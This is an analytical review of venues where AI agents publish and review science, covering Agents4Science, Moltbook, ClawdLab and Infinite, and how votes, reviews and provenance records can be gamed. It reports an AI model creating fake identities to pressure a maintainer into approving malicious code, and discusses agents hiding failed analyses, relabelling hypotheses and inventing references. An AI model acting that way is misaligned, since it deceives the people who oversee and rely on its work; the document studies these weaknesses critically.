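Agents4Science was a one-day online conference in October 2025, organised by researchers at Stanford University and the company Together AI. Its rules required an AI to be the main contributor to each paper, like the sole first author of an ordinary paper, and to do the coding, figures and writing. People could offer ideas, check outputs and give feedback.

Authors had to disclose how much humans and AI each contributed to four stages: forming the hypothesis, designing and running the experiment, analysing the data and writing the paper. They graded each stage by their own estimate, from A (at least 95% human) through B and C to D (at least 95% AI).

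*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored the remaining 253 from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average score of at least 4 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews, and the organisers accepted 48.

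Authors graded 23.3% of submissions D (fully AI-driven) at every stage, but only 14.9% of accepted papers. This works out to an acceptance rate of about 12% for the fully AI-driven papers and 21% for the others. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better work had more human involvement. They may be right, but only about seven fully AI-driven papers were accepted, so a gap of this size could be chance. Papers done mostly by AI at every stage (C or D) made up nearly the same share of submissions (56.7%) as of accepted papers (55.3%).

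The AI reviewers' scores differed widely, with GPT-5 averaging 2.3 and Gemini 4.2. On the papers that a person also reviewed, GPT-5's scores differed from the human's by 0.9 points on average, Claude's by 1.1 and Gemini's by 2.7. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless, rigorously evaluated, and highly impactful", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had left experiments unfinished or reported only the good results. No expert assessed the 174 papers that scored below 4, so nobody knows how many good papers the AI reviewers rejected.

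The AI reviewers found real mistakes, mostly contradictions within a paper. One paper named two different genes as its best biomarker, and another gave a statistic as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. Min Min Fong, an economist at Berkeley, told Science News about an error the reviewers would have had more trouble catching (*A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science*, 2025). Fong's team had used AI to study car towing in San Francisco, and the AI kept giving the wrong start date for a rule that waived towing fees. Fong found the error only by looking up the original source.

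Invented references were common. The organisers ran a program that searched the web for every reference, and in 142 of the 253 papers it found no match for at least one. Some of those unmatched references may still exist.

The most serious criticism came from Risa Wechsler, a Stanford astrophysicist who reviewed for the conference. She told Science News that the papers she saw were technically correct but "neither interesting nor important". She also warned that AI's technical skill can "mask poor scientific judgment". An economics professor, however, praised one accepted paper, a simulation of a job market with AI agents, as really interesting and well supported.

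### Similar servers

Several smaller sites now publish AI-written papers, often under confusingly similar names.

- AutoXiv requires a link to public code and to one fixed version of it. It listed 49 papers on April 22, 2026.
- AIxiv, which is separate from aiXiv, lets people post research done mostly or entirely by AI. An AI reviewer can score each article from 1 to 10.
- ai-archive.io opened in autumn 2025 and publishes both papers and reviews by AI.
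- clawXiv is a preprint server for AI-generated papers. A proposal with the same name, *ClawXiv* (2026), describes an archive of digitally signed papers that would check the files and signatures but leave scientific quality to authors and readers.
- GenRxiv is another archive of this kind, with its own rules on who may submit.

AutoXiv's requirement is the most useful of these for checking a claim, but it isn't enough. Ding and colleagues point out that the repository can be identical whether the agent obtained the reported number or only wrote plausible code.

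### What readers get, and what is still running

| Venue | Published beside the paper | How a reader can object |
|---|---|---|
| AgentRxiv | Basic metadata | By uploading another paper |
| aiXiv | DOI, acceptance status, credit to the model's developer and to any person who started the work | By commenting, or by adding an outside review |
| Agents4Science | Reviews and scores, human and AI shares of the work, warnings about references, code audits where available | By commenting on the public review site |

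Of the three, Agents4Science gives a sceptical reader the most material for checking claims. Its *Paper Submissions* lists rejected papers as well as accepted ones, with a column for the result of an AI agent's audit of the code. Bianchi and colleagues don't report how many papers passed that audit. The conference also had no rebuttal or revision stage, so authors couldn't formally respond to reviewers or fix mistakes that reviewers found.

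Of the three, only aiXiv seems to be operating as a public archive. It had a waiting list in August 2025, and by December the Open Access Tracking Project's *aiXiv* (2025) linked to a site offering free publication with AI or human review. Its current size is unclear, because Zhang and colleagues counted only the 84 proposals and ten papers generated for their own tests. AgentRxiv is software that researchers run on their own machines. More than 1,800 people registered for Agents4Science, but in August 2026 its website showed only the 2025 conference.

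## Moltbook, ClawdLab and Beach.science: votes and evidence requirements

aiXiv and Agents4Science put reviewers between an agent's paper and its acceptance. Moltbook, a social network that Matt Schlicht launched on January 28, 2026, has no such step. Agents post what they like and vote on each other's posts, and people can only read. It is a general forum full of cryptocurrency promotions, but the builders of several scientific platforms started from it, and researchers have measured in detail what its agents do.

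### 1.5 million accounts

Within three days Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz then found that anyone could open the site's database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Moltbook did not check that an "agent" was an AI or limit how many accounts a person could register. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration that one agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts.

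The database also held a login key for every agent, and outsiders could rewrite posts, which Wiz tested by changing one. Moltbook fixed these flaws about three hours after Wiz first made contact, but nobody can be sure that the earlier posts, votes and karma (the score an account earns from other accounts' votes) are genuine.

Later counts are hard to reconcile with this one. Moltbook later claimed more than 2.8 million agents on its homepage, as a screenshot in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) shows. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days and found only about 121,000 agents that had ever posted. Because nearly every agent with a linked X (formerly Twitter) account had one to itself, they conclude that there were no bot farms. But 71% of those X accounts had no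 description and only the default picture, and one person can open many such accounts. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found that 136 agent names had posted the same cryptocurrency command a total of 2,411 times. So the number of independent participants could be anywhere from a few thousand to a hundred thousand.

### Comments that nobody answers

On an open forum, a reader who finds an error can only post a comment and hope that the author responds. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, followed 223,316 comments from Moltbook's first week and found that 9.6% received a direct reply, compared with 36.2% in a sample from six technical forums on Reddit. Moltbook replies typically came within five seconds. In the Moltbook communities that Eziz classed as technical, which are the closest to science, only 1.7% of comments received a reply. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) puts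 the overall share of Moltbook comments with a reply at 6.5%, lower than Eziz's figure.

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of post authors never commented under their own posts. A classifier detected disagreement between messages in 0.01% of cases. It was trained on human debates and may have missed some arguments between agents, but even if it missed 99 of every 100 disagreements, only 1% of messages would have disagreed with the one before.

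Agents didn't vote much either. Of the 6.7 million comments, 97.3% had no upvotes, and the agent with the most karma had 235,000 points and four posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues also report that a post's length had almost no correlation with its votes (0.063). They take this as a sign that votes don't follow quality, but the evidence is weak because length is a poor measure of quality. They explain the missing votes more convincingly. Moltbook's agents fetch a checklist from the site at regular intervals and carry it out step by step, and the checklist included commenting but not voting.

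It isn't clear whether the votes agents did cast helped. Weidener and colleagues cite an early study in which karma pushed cryptocurrency promotions and anti-human manifestos to the top of the site. But *Agents in the Wild* finds that cryptocurrency posts scored lower than others, and concludes that voting gave some resistance to coordinated accounts but not enough.

### Why votes from free accounts are weak evidence

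A vote is evidence for a claim only if readers are more likely to cast it when the claim is true. Suppose independent readers approve 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones. Each approval then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.5, and ten approvals multiply them by about 58. If all ten come from the author's own accounts, the odds don't change, because the author would have cast those votes whether or not the claim was true.

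Extra accounts can also outvote honest readers, in what security researchers call a Sybil attack. If 101 of these readers vote on a false claim, about 61 will reject it and 40 will approve it. The author needs 22 accounts to reverse the result, and the average owner in Wiz's count had 88.

Banning self-votes does little to stop them. ERC-8004, a standard for recording agents' reputations on a blockchain, prevents an agent's registered owner or operator from rating it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that people easily get around this rule, which only covers accounts the owner has declared, and that coordinated groups of reviewers can mass-produce ratings. Models may also try to fake support on their own. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities to press a software maintainer to approve malicious code, but the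 maintainer refused, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

Moltbook later held new posts until the agent had solved a maths puzzle. In the following week, the share of posts flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%, although the site had also loosened its rules on following other agents at the same time. The puzzle might keep out a person or a simple script, but it doesn't check whether the post is true. ScienceClaw's publishing platform, Infinite, ties karma to provenance instead, and ClawdLab tries to make votes matter less.

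### How ClawdLab handles a claim

Weidener and colleagues built ClawdLab, an open-source platform where agents work in small labs, in response to Moltbook. Agents and people propose research questions in a public forum and vote on them. Once a question attracts enough interest, anyone with an account can claim it and start a lab. Popularity helps determine which questions labs study, but it isn't supposed to influence their findings.

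Each agent in a lab has one of five roles, and the software restricts what it can do.

| Role | Tasks it may carry out |
|---|---|
| Scout | Literature reviews |
| Research analyst | Data analysis and longer research tasks |
| Critic | Critiques of finished work |
| Synthesizer | Combining results into a document |
| Principal investigator | All of these; also starts votes and opens and closes hypotheses |

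The roles can run on different models, so a critic won't necessarily miss the same errors as the analyst. The owner also writes a personality file for each agent, and might use it to tell a critic to challenge every result aggressively.

A task begins as a proposal. An agent with the right role picks it up, does the work and submits the result. If nobody objects, the principal investigator checks the result and calls a vote. Any lab member can object by filing a critique that lists specific problems and may propose a different task. The vote must then wait until the lab resolves the critique.

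The vote is valid only if at least half of the lab's active members, and no fewer than two, vote for or against the task. Abstentions don't count, and a simple majority decides whether the lab accepts the task.

The principal investigator gives the lab's hypothesis a separate verdict, closing it as proven, disproven, pivoted (dropped in favour of another hypothesis) or inconclusive. Only one hypothesis can be active at a time, and the software marks the old one as pivoted when a new one opens.

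### One task from proposal to verdict

Suppose a lab has one agent in each role and wants to test whether more than 10% of a public database's active-site labels for a family of enzymes are wrong. The active site is the small part of an enzyme that catalyzes the reaction, and the label gives its position in the protein chain.

The principal investigator opens this hypothesis and proposes the task of comparing the labels of 400 enzymes with their known structures. The scout can't take the task, because it is an analysis. The research analyst takes it and sends the data to an analysis service through ClawdLab's own server, which holds the passwords for outside services and stores each request and result. The request can include a content hash of the dataset. The service finds 60 mismatches, or 15%, and the analyst submits the task as completed.

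The critic objects because in many of the mismatches, the label and the structure differ by the same number of positions. The database numbers positions from the start of the chain as the cell first makes it, but the structure files number them from the start of the trimmed, finished protein. The critic asks for a new comparison that aligns the sequences first, and the task enters its critique period.

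When the analyst does this, 28 mismatches (7%) remain. The principal investigator repeats the comparison with a different service, also gets 28, and calls a vote. Three members approve, one rejects and one abstains. The lab accepts the task, and the principal investigator closes the hypothesis as disproven. If only 40 of the 400 enzymes had known structures, "inconclusive" would have been the better verdict.

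In this example, the critique found the error. Weidener and colleagues don't expect the vote to find such errors. They write that the vote confirms "process compliance with a tool-grounded definition of done", rather than the members' belief that the claim is true.

Weidener and colleagues ran a simpler demonstration themselves, in a lab called Protein Annotation Sanity Checker. The principal investigator asked for three literature reviews and later added two more, and a scout worked through them. A synthesizer then joined, found two accepted reviews, and within five minutes had combined them into a summary and posted its conclusions. The paper describes no critic, objections or rejected tasks in this lab. If the principal investigator and the scout were the only members when the lab accepted those reviews, the scout must have voted on its own work, because each review needed two votes.

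### If the principal investigator is wrong or dishonest

Weidener and colleagues argue that this design resists Sybil attacks without a special defence. If an operator adds fifty agents to a lab, they become scouts, analysts and critics, who do more research but cannot start a vote. The principal investigator is supposed to call a vote only after checking the evidence with an outside tool. Weidener and colleagues concede that a malicious principal investigator could accept work without evidence, but reply that the results, tool outputs, critiques and votes are public, so anyone can audit them.

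This argument only covers false claims that get accepted. Fifty extra agents could also vote down a correct result, or keep filing critiques so that the vote never happens. An operator who can't corrupt another lab's principal investigator might start their own lab and supply its principal investigator. That lab would have all five roles, a critic that raises trivial objections, and a unanimous vote.

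An honest mistake could get through just as easily. The principal investigator chooses the tool, reads its output and decides whether the output is good enough, and no one else has to repeat the check. The principal investigator can also check work it did itself. In the enzyme example, a principal investigator that reran the first comparison with a second service would have got 15% again if that service had also ignored the numbering. A supervising agent can catch results that a helper invented, as the main agents did in Kirgis's study, but it is harder to catch a comparison that runs properly and answers the wrong question.

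ClawdLab's evidence requirements may also be weaker than its other rules. Software enforces the roles, the order of the steps and the quorum, but the evidence requirements are in a document listing what the principal investigator should check. On Moltbook, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents obeyed hard limits at once; for example, a cap on new accounts cut their first-day activity by 88%. Advice such as "upvote good posts" had no effect unless it became a step in the checklist. A clear list of checks might therefore work reasonably well in ClawdLab, but an instruction to verify the evidence carefully might not.

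The principal investigator could also misuse the verdicts. After finding that 7% of the labels are wrong, it could open a new hypothesis that more than 5% are wrong and close that one as proven. The software would mark the first hypothesis as pivoted rather than disproven. ClawdLab keeps the old versions, so a careful reader could discover this, but someone who saw only the final verdict would not.

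A public audit covers only what went through ClawdLab's server, but the agents can also run code and search the web with their own tools on their owners' machines. An analyst could try a hundred comparisons there and submit only the best one through the official service, and the log would show a single successful analysis.

### What the tools can't check

Weidener and colleagues suggest that a proof checker could verify a mathematical result and that a folding service, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, could verify a structure. A proof checker can settle whether a proof is valid, and EinsteinArena similarly relies on programs to decide claims. The folding service, however, returns another prediction, which could be wrong for the same reason as the first. Agreement between the two predictions is some evidence, but much weaker than a laboratory measurement.

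For a literature review, a program can confirm that the cited papers exist and perhaps that a quotation is accurate, but it can't easily detect whether the scout left out conflicting papers. The demonstration lab produced only literature reviews and a summary of them, so the example tests the tool check where it is weakest. Tools also can't determine whether 10% was a sensible threshold for the enzyme labels.

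No one has published an evaluation of ClawdLab. When Weidener and colleagues described it in early 2026, it was a prototype that ran only their own team's agents. They had not tested it with outside agents or deliberate attacks, or compared it with a single agent on the same tasks. They planned to add signed claims and automatic detection of suspicious voting before letting outsiders join. They disclose that they developed the platform and that the companies behind it employ or pay them. The case for ClawdLab therefore rests on its design, and is strongest for claims that an outside program can settle.

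### Beach.science pays in computing

The same team built Beach.science, also called Science Beach, as a looser forum alongside ClawdLab. Any agent can post a hypothesis, and other agents or people can criticise it or run an analysis. Agents can use templates for roles such as peptide analyst, but the templates don't limit them to that work. A lab on ClawdLab could take up a promising idea from the forum.

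Beach.science plans to reward good work with computing credits, though the reward system was not running when Weidener and colleagues wrote their paper. Each post costs the agent's owner money for model use, and the credits would help pay for more. The platform would score posts on rigour, novelty and usefulness to other agents, as measured by how much those agents engage with the work and cite it. Engagement and citations are effectively votes, and an operator with many accounts could supply both. Because the credits would be worth money, operators would have more reason to cheat than they had with karma.

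Molecule, one of the companies behind the forum, held a one-week competition in March 2026 with $2,500 in prizes. Molecule's *What happens when you give scientific AI agents a research forum* reports that one part rewarded hypotheses that were new, testable and grounded in real literature. The other rewarded agents that could run for the whole week without crashing, overspending or wandering off topic. Molecule considers wandering off topic a bigger problem than the quality of the science. It says its own teams were satisfied with the science when agents used their tools properly. Molecule also plans to offer bounties to laboratories that test the highest-scoring hypotheses, which would give the forum evidence that people can't produce by creating extra accounts.

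So far, Beach.science has mainly shown that agents can produce many hypotheses. Weidener and colleagues counted 52 agents, 924 hypotheses and 2,206 comments. A speaker in a later AlphaGrowth presentation, *Science Beach Virtual Lab Updates*, reported 608 agents, 2,300 hypotheses and 11,000 comments. Comments per hypothesis rose from about two to nearly five. These counts don't show how many hypotheses anyone tested or how many were right.

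Weidener and colleagues describe two early examples. In one, an agent posted a hypothesis about how a molecule binds to a protein and a preliminary analysis. In the other, an agent proposed an improved peptide to keep the protein MDM2 from binding to p53, a protein that helps prevent tumours. The agent chose the tools and assessed the limitations itself, but its operator had to remind it to check its results, tell it when to post and help it install software. Neither example included a laboratory test.

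### Agent4Science and ClawInstitute

Agent4Science, which is unrelated to the Agents4Science conference, comes from Chenhao Tan's group at the University of Chicago. People give agents different personalities and areas of expertise, and the agents share papers, write reviews and debate. The group also offers Flamebird, open-source software for running such agents. UChicago CS says the aim is for agents to learn from each other under human direction, but reports no results. Agents that debate a paper may find contradictions in it, as the AI reviewers at Agents4Science did, but debate alone won't show whether the data are real.

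ClawInstitute, which researchers at Harvard launched in March 2026, has gone further in testing what its agents propose. Zitnik Lab's *Claw Institute* (2026) describes it as a research exchange where agents publish ideas, challenge claims and build on each other's work. The agents share ToolUniverse, a library of more than 1,000 scientific tools, so an agent that doubts an analysis can often check it by running the same tool.

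In an early test, the agents looked for mutations that would make a protein work better. They searched protein databases and proposed changes, and the researchers then revealed results from already completed laboratory experiments. The agents used these results to choose the next mutations, over several rounds. John (2026) reports in *Kempner Researchers Create Social Network for “AI Scientists” to Collaborate* that the agents' proposals improved over time.

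This is a better test than a vote, because the agents couldn't change the laboratory results and saw them only one round at a time. But the researchers were replaying old experiments, and if those results had been published, the models might have seen them in training. John also gives no figure for the improvement and no comparison with one agent working alone, so the test doesn't show that discussion between agents helped.

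Ada Fang, who co-leads the project, told John that models tend to be very similar and agreeable, which makes their discussions less productive. She said that agents left to talk among themselves produce nothing useful, so people still have to set the direction. Her team is now exploring how to test the agents' new hypotheses in real laboratories.

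## ScienceClaw and Infinite: claims published with their computational history

Infinite is a website from an MIT laboratory where AI agents publish scientific findings. Its design borrows from Moltbook, according to the laboratory's guide to the software (lamm-mit, *Infinite*), and it has similar topic communities, votes and karma. Unlike on Moltbook, an agent can attach a record of the computations behind a claim. The same laboratory makes ScienceClaw, open-source software that gives agents more than 300 scientific tools, including literature searches, protein databases and simulation programs. *Autonomous Agents Coordinating Distributed Discovery Through Emergent Artifact Exchange* (Wang, Marom and colleagues, 2026) describes both systems and four investigations that agents carried out with them.

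### The argument for a governed platform

Wang and colleagues argue that agents' discoveries are valuable only if they can be "read, trusted, and contested". Suppose two agents each post that a certain mutation would help a peptide (a short chain of amino acids) bind to a receptor. One agent studied the receptor's structure, compared related peptides and scored every possible mutation. The other searched a database for the receptor's name and paraphrased the abstracts it found. Both posts might contain the same confident paragraph, and Wang and colleagues write that no peer could tell the deep investigation from the keyword search without a governed platform, meaning a site whose rules fix who may post, what a post must contain, how others judge it and what sanctions apply.

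Some evidence suggests that prose is a poor guide here. *ResearchClawBench* (2026) gave research tasks to seven agent systems and compared their reports with lists of the evidence a good answer needed. All seven scored between 71 and 77 for professionalism, higher than for depth or comprehensiveness. But professionalism and depth each correlated at most weakly with how much of the needed evidence a report contained.

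This supports publishing a record of the work, but it doesn't show that votes and karma are needed too, since an agent could attach the same record to a paper on an ordinary preprint server. Rules help if they make agents supply the record, but in the April 2026 guide, lamm-mit marks the list of artifacts in an Infinite post as optional. The agent that only ran a keyword search can therefore leave it out. A careful reader would at least notice the omission and could treat it as a warning.

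### The artifact record

Every six hours, a ScienceClaw agent reads recent posts on Infinite, looks for an open question, forms a hypothesis, runs up to five tools and posts what it found. Each tool call produces an artifact with the following fields.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique random code |
| Type | The kind of output, such as literature results or protein data |
| Producer and skill | The agent and the tool it ran |
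| Investigation, time and version | The topic, the time of the run and the version of the record's format |
| Payload | The tool's full output, unchanged |
| Content hash | A SHA-256 fingerprint of the payload |
| Parents | The identifiers of the artifacts it came from |
| Quality flag | A mark for the quality of the result |
| Open needs | Up to two requests for data that would advance the investigation |

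SHA-256 is a standard function for computing content hashes. The software first writes the payload in a fixed order and format, so the same data always give the same hash.

In this design the hash covers the payload but not the list of parents, so someone who could edit the record could attach a result to a more respectable source and the hash would still match. *Cross-domain benchmarks reveal when coordinated AI agents improve scientific inference* (Wang and Buehler, 2026), a follow-up on the same system, gives a formula that hashes the whole artifact, including its parents. Its text still describes hashing the payload, so it isn't clear which version the software uses.

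Open needs let agents work together without a manager. An agent that has found a promising peptide but can't predict its toxicity can ask for a prediction, and another agent with the right tool can supply it. Agents rank open needs by the score 2 × novelty + centrality + 0.5 × depth + 0.2 × age.

Novelty is 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of times someone has already met the need. Centrality counts similar requests from the same investigation. Depth is the number of links between the requesting artifact and the start of its graph, and age is the logarithm of one plus the waiting time in minutes. Suppose five agents request data on the same protein and nobody has answered. One of the requests comes from an artifact two links deep and has waited six hours. With natural logarithms, its score is 2 + 5 + 1 + 1.2, or about 9.2. One earlier answer would reduce it to 8.2.

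### Posts and the links between them

A post on Infinite has a title, free text, and separate fields for its hypothesis, method, findings, data sources, open questions and tools. Older formats such as nanopublications had already turned scientific claims into machine-readable records. Infinite adds two diagrams, one showing which agents exchanged results or replied to each other, and one showing how each tool's output fed into the next.

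An agent can also link one post to another in four ways. Suppose the first post reports that a mutation raises a peptide's predicted fitness.

- Cite: a second post uses the result as background.
- Extend: a second post tries the same mutation in a related peptide.
- Replicate: a second post repeats the analysis with a new run.
- Contradict: a second post reports that the mutation lowers the score.

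On Moltbook, all four would be comments or new posts, and a program would have to infer the type of each. With typed links, a program could list every claim on the site that another post contradicts. But the agent that makes a link chooses its type, and Wang and colleagues describe no check that a "replicate" link leads to a new run. The link types also don't include failed replication, so an agent would have to file one under "contradict" or explain it in the link's description.

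In each cycle, an agent looks for posts that cite or contradict its own, but it doesn't have to answer them, correct its claim or withdraw it. According to lamm-mit's *ScienceClaw*, agents looking for their next question give high priority to posts with a vote score below −5 or more than ten comments. A heavily disputed claim should therefore attract new work, even if its author never replies.

### Tracing one number

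In the first case study, agents looked for a peptide that might bind to SSTR2, a receptor common on certain tumours. They proposed MGLKNFFLKTFTSC, where each of the 14 letters stands for an amino acid. Wang and colleagues report that it weighs about 1,639 daltons (Da), one dalton being roughly the mass of a hydrogen atom. This is a drawback because the approved drug octreotide weighs only 1,019 Da.

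Where did the 1,639 come from? Wang and colleagues describe the steps in prose, and a simplified graph of them would look like this.

| Artifact | Tool | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| A. Known peptide sequences | Literature search | None |
| B. Scores for mutations of a starting peptide | ESM-2, a language model for proteins | A |
| C. Weight of the proposed peptide | ProtParam, a standard calculator | B |
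| D. Weights of approved drugs | PubChem, a chemical database | None |
| E. Comparison in the post | Language model | C and D |

A reader who starts at E can see that the weight came from a calculator at C and wasn't made up by a language model. The graph also shows that a mistake in A or B would carry over into the final comparison.

Anyone can check this number by hand by adding the standard average masses of the peptide's 14 amino acids and one water molecule. The total is 1,637.0 Da for the proposed peptide and 1,639.9 Da for the starting peptide, AGCKNFFWKTFTSC. The published figure fits the starting peptide better. Perhaps an agent gave ProtParam the wrong sequence, or somebody copied the wrong row.

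A difference of two or three daltons doesn't affect the conclusion, since both peptides are far heavier than octreotide. But readers can't tell from the graph alone which explanation is right. They would need the payload of C, which Infinite doesn't have.

### Registration, karma and human steering

An agent that registers on Infinite must prove that it can use the tools it lists. In the example from lamm-mit's February 2026 guide, *Infinite*, the agent lists PubMed, a free database of medical papers, and sends back a search result marked as successful. Wang and colleagues say the server verifies a signature and runs tests specific to each capability, including one that checks that the output has the expected format. This probably stops accounts that can't run anything, but an agent that can search PubMed may still be unable to judge what it finds.

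Each account can publish one post every 30 minutes, which still allows 48 a day. It can also make 50 comments and cast 200 votes a day. An agent loses 20 karma points for posting a near-copy of a recent post. lamm-mit also lists a penalty for publishing five posts within an hour, which the half-hour limit should make impossible.

Karma determines an agent's tier.

| Tier | Karma | Rights |
|---|---|---|
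| Banned | −100 or less | None |
| Shadowban | −100 to −20 | Can post, but the site hides the posts by default; can't vote |
| Probation | −20 to 50 | Can post, comment and vote |
| Active | 50 to 200 | Full participation |
| Trusted | 200 or more, plus a reputation score of at least 1,000 | Can also moderate and create communities |

Communities can set their own karma minimums for posting. In February, an agent needed 10 points to post in biology, and 30 points and a verified account to post in protein design.

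People can intervene in two ways. A "chat" comment goes into the agent's journal and may influence its later work. A "redirect" puts a new question at the top of the agent's queue, so its next cycle starts there. This is the most direct way to contest a claim on Infinite. For example, someone who doubted the 1,639 Da figure could use a redirect to have the agent recalculate it. Someone could also use a redirect to draw an agent away from an awkward result.

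### What the four investigations found

| Case study | Agents | Tools | Artifacts | Average graph depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peptide design | 10 | 23 | 177 | 2.15 |
| Lightweight ceramics | 8 | 10 | 73 | 2.25 |
| Resonance in biology, materials and music | 13 | 12 | 159 | 2.00 |
| Urban growth and grain boundaries | 9 | 23 | 52 | 2.00 |

Even the number of agents is not entirely clear. Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues report nine or ten agents in the main resonance study, with two more joining later, and eight in the urban-growth study.

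The peptide agents combined a published structure of the receptor, a comparison of related peptides and scores from ESM-2. According to Wang and colleagues, all three indicate that a short motif, K-T-C, anchors the peptide. The agreement is weaker than it sounds because ESM-2 was trained on natural protein sequences, so its scores rest partly on the same evidence as the comparison of related peptides.

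Some of the study's details are also hard to reconcile. The structural analysis puts K-T-C at positions 2 to 4, but none of the peptides that Wang and colleagues list has it there. In FCFWKTCT it occupies positions 5 to 7, and the starting peptide has K-T-F instead. The structure file may simply number the peptide differently. ESM-2 also favoured replacing the W at position 8, even though the agents had found that region to be the most conserved. The study concludes that ring-shaped peptides are more promising, but the peptide it proposes has only one cysteine (C) left, and a common way to close such a ring is to join two cysteines.

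None of this shows whether the peptide binds to the receptor. ESM-2 scores how plausible a sequence looks as a protein. The agents did not simulate the binding, and nobody made the peptide in a laboratory. Wang and colleagues call the results hypothesis-generating.

In the urban-growth study, the agents examined whether street networks and the boundaries between crystal grains in a metal or ceramic develop in similar ways. They found 18 papers in two groups that never cited each other. They extracted 33 concepts from each field and drew nine links between the fields, such as city block to crystal grain and street to grain boundary. They then fitted a power law to 60 data points assembled from the literature, and compared a simplified network of seven concepts from each field.

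Wang and colleagues consider the similarity of the two small networks one of the study's strongest results. They report the same degree sequence (the number of links each concept has) for both networks, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1. These numbers add up to 15, but the sum must be even because each link is counted once for each of the two concepts it connects, so no ordinary network can have this sequence. The sequence may contain a typing error or count links in one direction only.

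The agents also wrote a six-rule grammar that grows a branching pattern meant to represent both cities and grains. Not counting brackets and turns, the rules produce 5, 25, 85, 265 and 805 symbols after one to five steps. The published 805 is therefore correct, but the paper gives 3 for the first step, where the same count gives 5. A grammar that grows this way doesn't show that cities or metals follow it. The study produced an analogy explicit enough for other people to test, but Wang and colleagues accept that it found no shared mechanism, that tests on seven concepts have little statistical power, and that the similarity appears only after heavy simplification.

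The other two studies also produced only computational results. In the ceramics study, agents screened 212 materials for low density and high stiffness, and seven stable ones passed. The two best, boron carbide and boron suboxide, are well-known superhard ceramics, which suggests that the screening works. Two less familiar materials also passed, but the agents put the chances of making them successfully at only 38% and 31%. In the resonance study, agents compared 39 objects, from cricket wings to Bach chorales, and designed a ribbed membrane to fill a gap between them. Wang and colleagues describe the design as physically validated, but the validation was a computer simulation.

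### The human share

Wang and colleagues state that no human intervened in the scientific work of any of the four investigations. However, people wrote the reports and made the figures for the ceramics and resonance studies. Those figures are captioned "agent-generated", which may mean only that agents did the analysis behind them. According to the paper's list of contributions, co-authors also "developed and analyzed" the ceramics and urban-growth investigations.

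A reader on Infinite might not learn any of this, because an artifact's record names the agent that produced it but has no field for human help. Agents4Science, by contrast, required authors to rate the human and AI share of each stage.

### What an outsider can recompute

The full payloads stay on the computer of the agent that produced them. Infinite receives only each payload's hash and the artifact's identifier, type, tool, producer and parents. If the agent later shares a payload, anyone can hash it and confirm that it hasn't changed. But nobody can recover the data from the hash, so readers can't check the payload if the agent's owner deletes it or refuses to share it.

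An outsider could instead run the same tool again. This is easy for ProtParam, which needs only the sequence. It is harder for a literature search, because PubMed adds papers all the time, and a language model's summary will probably differ on each run. A repeated calculation can produce the same hash if the inputs stay fixed. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026), which tests ways of spotting new research topics early, froze 1,334 PubMed files in August 2026. It recorded the hash of a benchmark result on September 4 and got an identical one on October 7.

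A system can also store data so that its hash serves as its address. *ClawXiv* proposes to do this with each paper's complete bundle of files, using Swarm, a decentralised storage network. Anyone with the hash could then fetch the bundle for as long as somebody pays for storage.

Other agents on the same computer are better placed than outsiders to check a result, because they can read each other's payloads and build on them. As of June 2026, lamm-mit says this kind of coordination works only within a single machine, so the agents best able to check a result are likely to have the same owner as the agent that produced it.

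The best reply comes from Wang and Buehler's follow-up. For four new tasks, they put the frozen artifacts and scoring code in a public repository and linked to the full investigation records on Infinite. Language models helped collect the evidence, but ordinary scripts calculated the results. In the exoplanet task, for example, a candidate planet gets 0.25 points if the dip in starlight has the right shape, 0.25 if the star looks suitable, 0.20 each for archival support and follow-up observations, and up to 0.10 for early evidence. Readers can recalculate these scores from the published artifacts. They would need the literature only to check whether the agents judged each piece of evidence correctly.

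### Whether sharing artifacts gives better answers

Wang and Buehler also tested whether several agents that pass artifacts to each other do better than a simpler method. In three of their tasks, the system had to tell real events from similar non-events. Each score below is the chance of ranking a random real event above a random non-event, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Task | Coordinated agents | Single-agent summary |
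|---|---|---|
| Spotting the spread of insect- and tick-borne diseases | 0.944 | 0.736 |
| Telling planets from false alarms | 0.955 | 0.951 |
| Recognising past scientific revolutions | 0.969 | 0.969 |

Two of the three comparisons are effectively ties. The gap is large in the disease task, but the two methods used different information. The coordinated score used the dates on which climate, ecological and medical warning signs appeared, whereas the single-agent summary used only the number of signs present. One agent with the same dates might have done just as well. The test set was also small, with 12 outbreaks or expansions and 12 controls that the researchers had selected from history.

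The fourth task turned molecules into musical harmonies. Among the three nearest neighbours, the method found similar drugs slightly less often than a standard chemical comparison (27% against 29%), but it did much better on the single nearest neighbour (69% against 31%).

Wang and Buehler conclude that adding agents doesn't automatically improve performance. In the tied cases, they say the system gave a clearer record of how it reached the answer. That record is useful to a sceptical reader, but it doesn't make the answer more likely to be true.

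### Karma and the depth of provenance

Wang and colleagues write that "Karma correlates directly with artifact chain depth". They mean that agents with longer chains of linked results earn more votes and influence, which encourages thorough work. But the paper gives no data for this, neither a correlation coefficient nor karma scores for any agent. The average chain depths in its four studies range only from 2.00 to 2.25, which is too narrow to show much of a pattern.

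The February rules even let agents earn karma without any provenance. Each comment immediately earned two points, so an agent that posted 50 comments a day would have 500 karma after five days. lamm-mit calculated reputation by adding karma, two points per comment and several other terms, none of which measured provenance. After those 250 comments, the agent would have a reputation of 1,000 and meet both thresholds for the Trusted tier without any upvotes or artifacts. It would only have to wait for its seven-day probation to end.

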